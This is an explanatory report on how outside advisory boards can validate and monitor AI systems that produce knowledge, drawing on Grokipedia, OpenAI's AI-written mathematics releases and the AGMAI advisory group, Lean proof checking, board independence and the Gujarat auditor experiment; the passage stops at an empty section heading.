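# Advisory boards for AI knowledge systems: what outside experts can validate and monitor

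## What is an AI knowledge system, and what is an advisory board asked to do?

An AI knowledge system is an AI system whose makers intend people to rely on its output as knowledge, such as proofs, research findings, summaries of evidence, or entries in a reference work. An advisory board is a standing group of outside experts who review what the system produces and recommend changes, while the organisation that runs the system makes the decisions. One reason to have a board is that these systems write far more than their makers can check, and much of it reaches readers who can't easily check it themselves.

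Some AI knowledge systems write proofs or research papers. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, including claimed solutions to hundreds of open questions, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Other systems summarise evidence or answer medical questions. Clinicians sent one of them, OpenEvidence, 271 million queries between January 2024 and June 2026. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* takes this figure from a study of the company's own data, whose co-authors include three employees. Others write reference works, such as Grokipedia, Elon Musk's encyclopedia. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) counted 32 errors in the entry about him, which was labelled "fact-checked by Grok".

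Adair could count them because he was the subject and had founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Most readers of a reference entry have neither advantage. Even professionals often look up topics outside their specialty. TechTarget reports that about 70% of the queries surgeons sent to OpenEvidence concerned non-surgical topics.

### How a language model comes to make a claim

Large language models generate the text in these systems. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In training, a program runs huge amounts of text through the model and adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, so that the model predicts the next token better. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The same process can produce a correct or an incorrect date of birth,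 and nothing in the finished sentence shows which it is.

Many systems also search for documents and put passages from them into the model's input before it writes. This can improve accuracy, but it makes the origin of a claim harder to trace. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) built an encyclopedia without any search because, they argue, outside passages make it hard to separate what the model learned in training from what the search supplied. They had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, write roughly a million entries from its parameters alone, starting with the engineer Vannevar Bush and following the links the model put into each entry.

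Citations don't establish where an answer came from either. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that writes machine-learning papers, from idea to finished manuscript. To add references, the system searches a literature database and compares the results with the manuscript over 20 rounds. A reference added this way may support the sentence beside it without being the source of that sentence. Many models also write out reasoning before an answer. They generate this text token by token, as they do the answer, so it is some evidence of how the answer came about, but not a recording of the computation.

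### The output, the process record and the model

A reviewer can therefore examine three different things, and a good result on one of them doesn't guarantee a good result on the others.

The output is the finished text that readers get. Reviewers can often check it without knowing how the system made it. A computer can verify a proof written in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, however its steps were produced. Readers can also find some errors in proofs written in ordinary prose. OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts the day after release because of a sign error, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

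The usual way to check an encyclopedia is to break each entry into single claims and look each one up. *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a companion to their first paper, describes an audit of 20,092 claims on 2,010 subjects, with a second language model as the judge. On a random sample of GPT-5-mini's subjects, checked against Wikipedia, the evidence supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2%, and was insufficient to settle the remaining 30.5%. The unsettled share matters when planning a review because a reviewer who can't find evidence for a claim has neither caught an error nor confirmed a fact. LLMpedia's own entry, *Scientific Advisory Board*, includes a typical example, the claim that oversight of such boards sometimes includes auditors from KPMG or Deloitte. The claim is plausible, but a conscientious reader could spend an afternoon trying to verify it.

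The process record consists of the logs, code, prompts, sources and intermediate steps that led to an output. For a paper by the AI Scientist, it would include the ideas the system proposed and dropped, the code it wrote and ran, and the notes it kept in the style of a laboratory journal. Yamada and colleagues list incorrect implementations of the main idea among the system's common failures. When this happens, the manuscript may describe a different experiment from the one the code ran, and someone who has only the manuscript is unlikely to notice.

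The record can also change how much evidence a correct output provides. OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to its model and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Each proof can be checked on its own, but estimating how often the model succeeds also requires the number of problems it was given. OpenAI published that number, summaries of the model's reasoning and estimates of computing cost, but not the prompts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks claims that a single AI agent solved a problem in one go should count as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Checking every proof would not resolve his doubt, which is about how the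 results were produced.

That leaves the model and its assumptions, meaning anything the system takes for granted. Some assumptions are documented. Saeed and Razniewski warn that their pipeline may merge different places that share the bare name Dresden, so in effect it assumes that each name refers to one subject. Other assumptions become visible only in the system's behaviour. One Grokipedia entry says that Adair spent 19 years in minor league baseball, managed the Chicago White Sox and later won a Pulitzer Prize in journalism. The baseball career belongs to another Bill Adair, who died in 2002. Grokipedia discloses no methodology, Saeed and Razniewski note, so an outsider can only guess from the entry that the system made a similar assumption about names. Still other assumptions are in the learned parameters, undocumented and not yet apparent in any output that anyone has read. For example,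 a medical model that treats every patient as an adult could give answers that look fine for months, until somebody asks about a dose for a child.

Checking facts one by one can miss an assumption completely. Saeed and Razniewski had the same models write about the same subjects under left-leaning, neutral and conservative editorial personas. In GPT-5-mini's entries on the Malay people, all three versions asserted the same facts, but the left-leaning one contained 13 terms from a list of left-associated vocabulary and the neutral one contained 2. For any one model and topic, the persona moved factual precision (the share of supported claims among those the evidence could settle) by at most 3.6 percentage points. A fact-checker would probably have passed all three versions without learning anything about the instruction that shaped them.

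### Validation and monitoring

Validation means testing, at a given time, whether a system's output is good enough for a stated use. At a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025), Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face argued that an assessment has to start from the system's purpose, and warned against relying on general performance benchmarks. A system that is good enough to help a specialist find a half-remembered clinical trial may not be good enough to tell a junior doctor what to prescribe, even if its output is identical.

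Monitoring means repeating such tests while the system is in use to detect when it gets worse. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI told the National Academies workshop that models behave differently once deployed than they do in controlled safety assessments, and that evaluators need to test again as conditions change.

OpenEvidence grew from 355 active users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to TechTarget. A validation from January 2024, when a few hundred clinicians used the service, would be weak evidence of how well it answers the questions that hundreds of thousands now ask.

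A knowledge system can also become inaccurate because it isn't updated. Grokipedia stopped updating in the spring of 2026, according to a report by researchers Renée DiResta and Ronald Robertson that Adair cites, and by his account it resumed only in late September. An entry on a drug that was correct in March could have been wrong by August even if its text hadn't changed. Monitoring also depends on validation to provide a baseline. Without an earlier result from a comparable test, a board that finds errors can't tell whether there are more than before.

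### How a board differs from a peer reviewer, an auditor and a regulator

All four judge somebody else's work, and people use their names loosely. The four differ in what they may see and what they may decide.

| | What they may see | What they may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory board | What the organisation agrees to show: output, and perhaps process records or access to the model | Nothing binding. The board recommends, and publishes its views if its terms allow |
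| Peer reviewer | One manuscript, with whatever the authors attach | Nothing binding. The reviewer advises an editor or organiser, who accepts or rejects |
| Auditor | The material that a contract or a law opens to inspection | Whether the system meets set criteria, but usually not what happens next |
| Regulator | What the law allows it to demand | What the maker must change, and what penalty follows, within the limits of the law |

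Peer review is the most familiar of these, and the AI Scientist has been through it. With the organisers' consent, Yamada and colleagues submitted three of its manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI system but not which ones. One of the three manuscripts received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the average acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it had the researchers not withdrawn it, as they had planned from the start. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so acceptance was not a demanding test. The researchers had chosen the three manuscripts partly by checking that the code did what the idea required, so the check on the process record came from the system's own makers, before peer review. The reviewers' job ended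 with the scores, whereas a board that monitors has a duty to come back in, say, three months and see whether the system's next hundred papers are any worse.

An audit measures a system against a specific set of criteria and reports the findings to the company, the public or an authority. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes audits from assurance, a term borrowed from accounting. In the paper's definitions, audits examine outcomes, mostly after deployment, and tend to be punitive, while assurance also examines the processes behind the outcomes, continues throughout the system's life and aims to improve the system. The paper acknowledges that other researchers use "audit" for both. By these definitions, a board that meets every quarter and reads logs is doing something closer to assurance, though without the fixed rubric and report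 template that the paper proposes. Without a rubric, board members can raise problems that set criteria might miss, but their approval is harder to interpret than a pass against a published standard.

A regulator differs from the rest because its powers come from law. It can demand documents a company would prefer to keep private, and it can impose consequences. Experts who work for a regulator don't automatically share those powers. The European Union's scientific panel on AI, for example, advises the officials who enforce the rules.

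A board's title is a poor guide to its role. CSIRO's *Independent Oversight*, a page of guidance from Australia's national science agency, describes an "independent review board" that audits AI systems for compliance with laws and standards. The board's listed activities are planning review, continuous monitoring and the analysis of failures or near misses. This combines an auditor's remit with work that many advisory boards might do. The document that sets out a board's terms is a better guide, because it can exclude whole subjects. For instance, Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group* that the mathematicians who advise OpenAI have no role in how quickly the company advances its mathematical research.

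### The example encyclopedia

This report uses an invented case, the example encyclopedia, to show how much work a board can do. It is a medical reference work of one million entries, all written by an AI system, with an advisory board of nine experts. The size is realistic, since GPT-5-mini wrote 1,008,947 entries for Saeed and Razniewski.

Each quarter the nine experts review 300 entries and spend half an hour on each:

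300 entries × 0.5 hours = 150 hours of work per quarter.

Split equally, that is about 33 entries and just under 17 hours for each expert, which seems a fair amount to ask of people who have other jobs. This assumes one reader per entry. If two experts read each entry independently, the same 150 hours would cover only 150 entries. Reading the whole encyclopedia once, at 300 entries a quarter, would take about 833 years.

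Half an hour is comfortable for reviewing a short entry but tight for a long one. Grokipedia's entry on Adair the journalist runs to 5,600 words. At an ordinary reading speed of around 240 words a minute, an expert would need 23 minutes to read it, leaving seven to look anything up. That half hour covers only the output. If the experts also want to open the logs behind an entry or put test questions to the model, they have to take that time from the 150 hours or add to them.

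## What happened when mathematicians were asked to advise on AI-written proofs?

In September 2026, nine mathematicians formed a group to advise OpenAI, and any other AI company that wants advice, on how to publish proofs that AI systems write. The group got only part of what it asked for, even though mathematics ought to be an easy field for such a group, because a computer can check many of the proofs and the experts are used to arguing about the rest in public. Some of the disputes that followed were about questions that nobody can settle by reading a proof.

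### The Navier–Stokes announcement

On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether the equations can "blow up", meaning that a fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point, which can't happen in nature. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each. Howlett reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (2026) that OpenAI's proof shows blow-up occurs on rare occasions.

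About 10,000 AI agents, each a running copy of the model, worked on the problem for 88 hours and generated around 130 billion tokens. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the cost at roughly $6 million to $10 million, at OpenAI's prices for its most advanced public model. The agents produced a 166-page manuscript that mathematicians found very hard to read. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the manuscript doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. But few of his colleagues thought the proof was wrong, because OpenAI had also published a version of it in Lean.

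### What a proof checker guarantees

Formal verification, meaning the checking of a proof by computer, takes four steps in Lean.

1. The author writes definitions. For Navier–Stokes, these say what a fluid flow is, what it means for a flow to obey the equations, and what counts as blow-up.
2. The author uses these definitions to write the theorem as a formal statement.
3. The author writes the proof, which may cite earlier theorems that already have proofs in Lean.
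4. A small program called the kernel checks the proof. It accepts a step only if the step follows, by fixed rules of logic, from the axioms, the definitions and what it has already accepted.

If the whole proof passes, the formal statement follows from the axioms, barring a bug in the kernel. But Lean lets an author mark an unfinished step with a placeholder or add new axioms, so readers also need to check Lean's list of all the assumptions behind the theorem.

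Lean can't check that the formal statement means what people think it means. For example, it would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes and so there is no counterexample. Similarly, if an author mistakenly defined a fluid flow with conditions that no flow could meet, the theorem would pass the check without applying to any real flow. Somebody who knows the subject therefore has to read the definitions and the statement, which is usually far less work than reading the proof.

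Even if the formal statement is right, the accompanying paper may be wrong, since the paper and the Lean code are separate texts. On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge published *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a study of this problem in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. The study compares an inequality in Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper with the Lean code that the paper cites for it. The inequality in the paper is stronger, so the computer has checked a weaker claim than the paper makes. The study concludes that the Lean code does not guarantee that the written proof is correct.

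Hansen doesn't think this invalidates the result. He reckons the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem but differs from the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. That is possible, but it would mean the computer has checked only the proof in the Lean code, not the one readers see in the 166-page paper.

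How much expert work remains therefore depends on how people want to use the proof. An expert needs to confirm the formal statement for someone who only wants to know whether blow-up can happen, but needs to check the manuscript for a student who wants to learn the method from it. Most other knowledge systems have no such shortcut. For example, no kernel can check whether the dose in an entry of the example encyclopedia is right, because that doesn't follow from axioms.

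### The dispute over unpublished work

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of OpenAI's rival Anthropic had been nearing a solution to the same problem. The night before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster posted that they had found blow-up in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. Many in the field see this as a step towards Navier–Stokes. They published their preprints with Lean code, whereas OpenAI first described its result on a press call without showing the proof, as Stan reported in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (2026).

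Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress during the previous week and then used the same method. He also said the company had offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge. OpenAI, quoted by NPR, said it heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and then set its model to work on all the open ones. Sebastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied that the pair's work had influenced the result. "We did not use their prompt or models or proof," he told reporters. Howlett notes that the two approaches to Navier–Stokes are similar and that, by Bubeck's account, the model developed its proof over the weekend, after the date when Buckmaster says OpenAI heard the news.

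If a panel of experts read both sets of papers line by line and confirmed that the method was the same, that would fit both Buckmaster's account and OpenAI's. Two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had originally developed the method, and both sides could have started from their work. Finding differences wouldn't settle the matter either, since someone can borrow an idea and work out the details on their own.

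The process record could settle the dispute by showing what the agents received as input, what they looked up, and who at OpenAI knew what on which day. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's chatbot in their own research, so its logs might matter too. Buckmaster told NPR that when he says "they" knew about his work, he could mean the agents and not a person. If he is right, a sincere denial from OpenAI's staff would not be enough, because they might not know everything the agents had seen.

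### The letter and the advisory group

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". The signatories, who number 27 in later reports, argued that using famous open problems as AI benchmarks damages mathematics. Hairer (2026) reports in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the statement by 22 September.

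Ten days after the letter, OpenAI said that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had also solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It had begun training the model only on 28 August, and the pace had surprised its own mathematicians, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about forming its own advisory board. They declined and, with OpenAI's agreement, set up an independent group and invited others to join. Melanie Matchett Wood, a group member from Harvard, told The Harvard Crimson that they "didn't want to have any special relationship with OpenAI" (*Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards*, 2026).

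The group is called the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, or AGMAI. Its members include the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. Under the terms on its website, the nine members accept no payment for the work, publish their recommendations and offer them to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics. They have no decision-making power at any company. The Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, hosts the group and helps it with computing, legal questions and communications.

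OpenAI agreed that the group could offer unsolicited advice, comment on the company's effect on mathematics and publish its recommendations, according to El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite*. The group's remit did not include the pace of OpenAI's own research.

Hairer writes that the group's members have signed nothing that limits what they say in public, "besides the obvious confidentiality requirements". This suggests that OpenAI tells them some things before it tells everyone else. But neither his post nor its website specifies what the company must show them, or how early.

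AGMAI advises on how to release results, but its published terms don't commit it to checking proofs or judging whether a company has followed its advice. International Business Times reported that the group didn't endorse the mathematics in OpenAI's October release, but Engadget described the breakthroughs as "confirmed by" the group. Someone who read only the Engadget article would think that nine eminent mathematicians had validated the proofs.

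Hairer had expected something like this. He wrote that AI companies could ignore the group, and that it would be naive to think they wouldn't use its statements for publicity. He joined anyway, partly because mathematicians who refused to say how companies should behave would find it hard to complain later about what the companies did. Jerome Buzzi was doubtful, and argued in a comment under the post that if the companies had wanted to meet academic standards, they could easily have hired mathematicians.

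Buzzi's objection has some merit, since none of the standards were secret. But a mathematician on OpenAI's payroll probably could not have published a list of what the company should do. The list was useful because it gave outsiders something specific to compare the next release with.

### The recommendations and the October release

AGMAI asked mathematicians how to release AI-generated mathematics responsibly and received more than 600 replies. It published its advice on 29 September in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). If a mathematician fully understands an AI-written result and takes responsibility for it, the group recommends the usual procedure of posting a preprint, submitting to a journal, and giving talks to colleagues. The rest of its advice is mostly for results that nobody understands yet.

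OpenAI's next release contained many such results. OpenAI described the 722 manuscripts it released on 6 October as raw research data, not polished papers. It withdrew three the next day and revised another 14, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). News reports therefore give the total as either 722 or 719.

The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, each of which can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites repository figures showing that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. If each family has one main result, roughly 216 main results had no computer check. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI published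 abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 families.

OpenAI said that it had drawn on AGMAI's advice. The release compares with the recommendations as follows.

| What AGMAI recommended | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outside scientists can't use | No. OpenAI replied that it needs such tests to develop its tools |
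| Release significant results as soon as possible | Largely, for these manuscripts. It kept back a proof about Yang–Mills theory |
| Search the literature and cite earlier work that contains the same ideas | Partly. It promised better citations in future releases |
| Write each proof in the style of a normal mathematical paper | Partly. The quality of the writing varied greatly |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of changes | Partly. It used its own GitHub repository, where earlier versions stay public, and said it was exploring alternatives |
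| Don't treat results as marketing for a model | Disputed. Critics saw the release as a show of power |
| For each result, publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost | Mostly not. It gave no model name or prompts, reasoning for 10 families, and an average for computing |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible, and state clearly where this is missing | Partly. About 42% of main results had a Lean version |
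| Explain how the problems were chosen and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Partly. It said that it had posed about 4,000 problems, but didn't publish the unsolved ones |
| Pay for work that helps people understand the results, and let existing non-profit institutions allocate the money | Promised in part. It said it would fund workshops and conferences, but gave no dates |

According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI says it took the group's advice to heart, except for the request to stop testing problems on proprietary models. OpenAI had said from the start that AGMAI would not advise it on the pace of its research. The group put the request at the top of its recommendations anyway, and OpenAI turned it down. AGMAI was free to give unsolicited advice, but its advice on this subject had no visible effect.

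The claim that there was only one exception is too generous, because OpenAI also withheld most of the information outsiders would need to reconstruct how the model got its results. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi (2026) reports that one public line of the prompt told the model to resolve each problem in full even if the problem was "open". That line isn't enough for anybody to repeat the experiment.

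OpenAI hasn't published a list of the problems that the model failed to solve, so the model's success rate is unknown. Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives about 9%, but OpenAI published only results that it judged significant, so the model may have solved other problems too. Some of the published proofs may also be wrong, and a family need not correspond to exactly one problem. Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants OpenAI to publish the failures. Several mathematicians also suspected that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had generated some of the questions, because they were very specific or ran against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer when *Scientific American* asked about this, according to Infobae.

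Two of AGMAI's smaller requests would make expert checking much easier. It asked for each formal proof to come with a "challenge file", a short file containing the statement to be proved, which a tool called comparator matches against the full proof. An expert can then read the short file while the computer checks the long one. AGMAI also suggested including data that link each part of a paper to the corresponding part of the Lean code. Anyone looking for the kind of mismatch that Hansen's team found would then not have to work out first which code belongs to which lemma.

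### What readers found in the manuscripts

A single sign error led to the three withdrawals, because it invalidated a central argument and a construction that two further manuscripts relied on. All three manuscripts came from a group of results without Lean proofs, according to thezvi. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought that OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first. The company had done something close to this in August, when it published ten results, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

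The 17 manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew or revised make up about 2.4% of the 722. This is not an estimate of how many contain errors, because experts can have read only a small part of the material closely in the first few days. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the roughly 40-page list of summaries overwhelming. Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

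Opinions on the writing were mixed. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the manuscripts as AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited other authors better. AGMAI said the release was only the start of a process, because people would need time to understand the work, as ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports.

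### The Yang–Mills proof

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. It published the model's output for two of them, one in geometry and one in computer science, but held back the third, a proof about Yang–Mills theory.

Yang–Mills theory is a set of equations that physicists use to describe electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces. Its predictions match experiments extremely well, but mathematicians want a proof that the equations make sense without simplifying approximations. The Millennium problem is to prove both that the theory exists in this strict sense and that it predicts no massless particles, a property called the mass gap. OpenAI claimed to have proved existence.

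The model had produced a written proof on 9 September, and OpenAI finished the Lean version on 16 October, according to the announcement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department. OpenAI asked David Gross, a Nobel laureate in physics, to form an independent committee. He recruited Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov, as Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) reports. The committee kept the 1,147-page text private because its members wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. AGMAI called for its immediate release. OpenAI's outside advisers were now divided, and the text stayed private for about another month.

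On 10 November, after checking that the Lean code of about a million lines corresponded to the problem, the five physicists said they were satisfied and published the code. They still withheld the written proof, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

This was a reasonable way to divide the work, because five people can't read a million lines of code but can read a formal statement and let a computer check the rest. The result still depends on whether the statement is the right one, which a determined critic of the committee disputes. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a later post on the Columbia blog, quotes Jaffe and Witten's official description of the prize problem, which excludes proofs of "weak-existence (compactness)" unless they also establish further properties of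 the limit. A compactness argument shows that a series of approximations has some limit, but may reveal little about what the limit is like. The post claims that OpenAI's proof is of this kind and so leaves half of the prize problem unsolved.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on which properties of the limit the proof establishes, and whether those are the ones the description requires. Lean can help with the first question, because the properties are in the formal statements, but not with the second, which is about what a document written by two people means. Jaffe sat on the committee, so at least one member must have known the description well, and Witten, who belongs to AGMAI, called the proof a "very important milestone", but neither fact resolves the objection.

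Keeping the written proof private achieved little once the code was out. According to the same post, other groups were using AI agents within hours to turn the code into readable explanations. In late November the committee gave in to criticism and released the 1,147 pages, along with assessments of OpenAI's further claims about more complicated theories. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a third post on the blog, calls those assessments highly incomplete.

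The committee defended the delay by saying it had a responsibility to check an important claim before distributing it. But OpenAI had already announced the claim publicly, and for two weeks nobody outside the company and the committee could examine the code or the text. The delay would have been easier to defend if OpenAI had held back the announcement as well.

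## What makes a board independent of the company it advises?

A board is independent if its members can reach and publish a conclusion the company dislikes without being stopped or punished by the company. Few boards would fully pass this test, since a company that sets up a board usually also writes its rules. The most important rules cover who appoints, removes and pays members, who sets the agenda, what members must keep secret, whether the company must respond publicly, and whether any of the board's decisions are binding.

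### Who appoints and removes members

A company that picks its own board can pick people who already agree with it, without anyone being dishonest. If the makers of the example encyclopedia invite nine doctors who are all enthusiastic about AI, each will give sincere advice, and an outsider who looks up their qualifications will find nothing wrong.

The power to remove members or close the board starts to matter once the board is at work. In March 2019 Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on AI ethics. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of a conservative think tank, and Google dissolved the council about a week after announcing it. DeepMind, an AI lab that Google owns, appointed an independent panel in 2016 to review its work with British hospitals. The panel published annual reports in 2017 and 2018, but ended after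 Google announced late in 2018 that it would absorb DeepMind's health team.

Neither closure seems to have been punishment for anything the members wrote. But the members know that a company able to close a board to end a row, or to tidy up after a reorganisation, can also close it over a critical report.

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, named the first four members of a health advisory board in March 2026, including the cardiologist Eric Topol. They are meant to check product decisions, content quality and safety measures against medical evidence, according to Gend's *Perplexity Health Advisory Board* (2026), a blog post by a consultancy that sells advice on health AI. The post describes no fixed terms and no right to publish, and it acknowledges that the board's value depends on how much authority it has. Well-known doctors do have some one-time leverage, because they can always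 resign publicly.

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) recommends fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause. Staggered terms end in different years, so a company can't replace the whole board at once. Removal "for cause" requires a serious reason such as misconduct, and a disagreement isn't enough. The paper also recommends that the board control its own membership. That protects the board from the company, but members who pick their own successors may end up choosing friends, so it would help if some nominations came from elsewhere, such as a medical college or a learned society.

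### Who pays

Yoshino and Lemos both sit on Meta's Oversight Board, a Meta-funded group of outside experts who review the company's decisions about which posts to remove from Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Social Media Today reports that Meta recently considered abandoning the Board, then gave it another $13 million, enough to keep it running until at least 2028. The members were still reviewing Meta's decisions while the company considered whether to keep the Board. Outsiders can't tell whether this made the members more lenient, and that is itself a problem.

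Yoshino and Lemos therefore want funding that the company can't take back. This would stop a company from punishing a board halfway through its term. But the money still runs out, and a board in its last funded year is in much the same position as one the company pays year by year.

The best evidence on whether payment changes what reviewers report comes from factories in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

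Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required certain factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and water, and report to the state regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

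In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a two-year trial with four changes.

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- **Payment.** A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
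- **Re-checks.** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- **Bonus.** In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants still audited under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

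Under the old system, about 29% of auditors' readings across all pollutants falsely showed that a plant complied. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings fell just under the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it, but the re-checks put only 19% of plants in that range. Auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit, while the re-checks found 59%.

The rate of false compliance was 23 percentage points lower under the new system, a cut of about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement can't have come just from better firms joining the trial.

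About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the trial plants than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). This result is less solid than the one about false reports, because it depends partly on several very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine, because the plants had records of breaking the rules. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

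The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator treated them most harshly. When its inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the utilities in over 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases for plants at less than one and a half times the limit, so an honest report was a much smaller threat to them.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every trial plant got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but no trial group went without it for comparison. False reporting also didn't stop completely. Under the new system, 39% of the auditors' readings for airborne particles were still just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

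### What carries over to expert boards

The Gujarat finding that applies best to advisory boards is that the same audit firms reported differently when someone else chose and paid them. A company that defends its board by pointing to the members' integrity leaves out who chooses and pays them. However, the auditors depended on repeat business, whereas a professor who earns a small fee from a board can afford to lose it. Professors may want other things from an AI company, such as early access to models or research funding, and paying their fees from a central pool would not remove those incentives.

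Random assignment is harder with a board. Duflo and colleagues had 42 audit firms to work with in the first year, but there may be only a few dozen people who know both a medical specialty and AI well, and a board normally advises one company. It's easier to randomise which work each member reviews. In the example encyclopedia, someone outside the company could randomly draw the 300 entries and assign them to members, so the company can't steer difficult entries to a lenient reader.

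Re-checks would also be affordable, since having other experts re-read 20% of the entries each quarter would mean 60 entries and 30 hours of work. The results would be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, where two teams measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers. Two cardiologists can honestly disagree about whether a sentence is misleading. But if the board keeps passing entries that the outside experts would fail, and the reverse hardly ever happens, the board is probably too lenient. A bonus for matching the re-check seems like a bad idea here, because it would reward members for guessing what their colleagues will think.

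The biggest difference is that the factories had a regulator. They cleaned up because they could lose their electricity after an honest report. An advisory board has no such penalty behind it, so a company may ignore an honest report unless customers or the authorities act on it.

### Who sets the agenda

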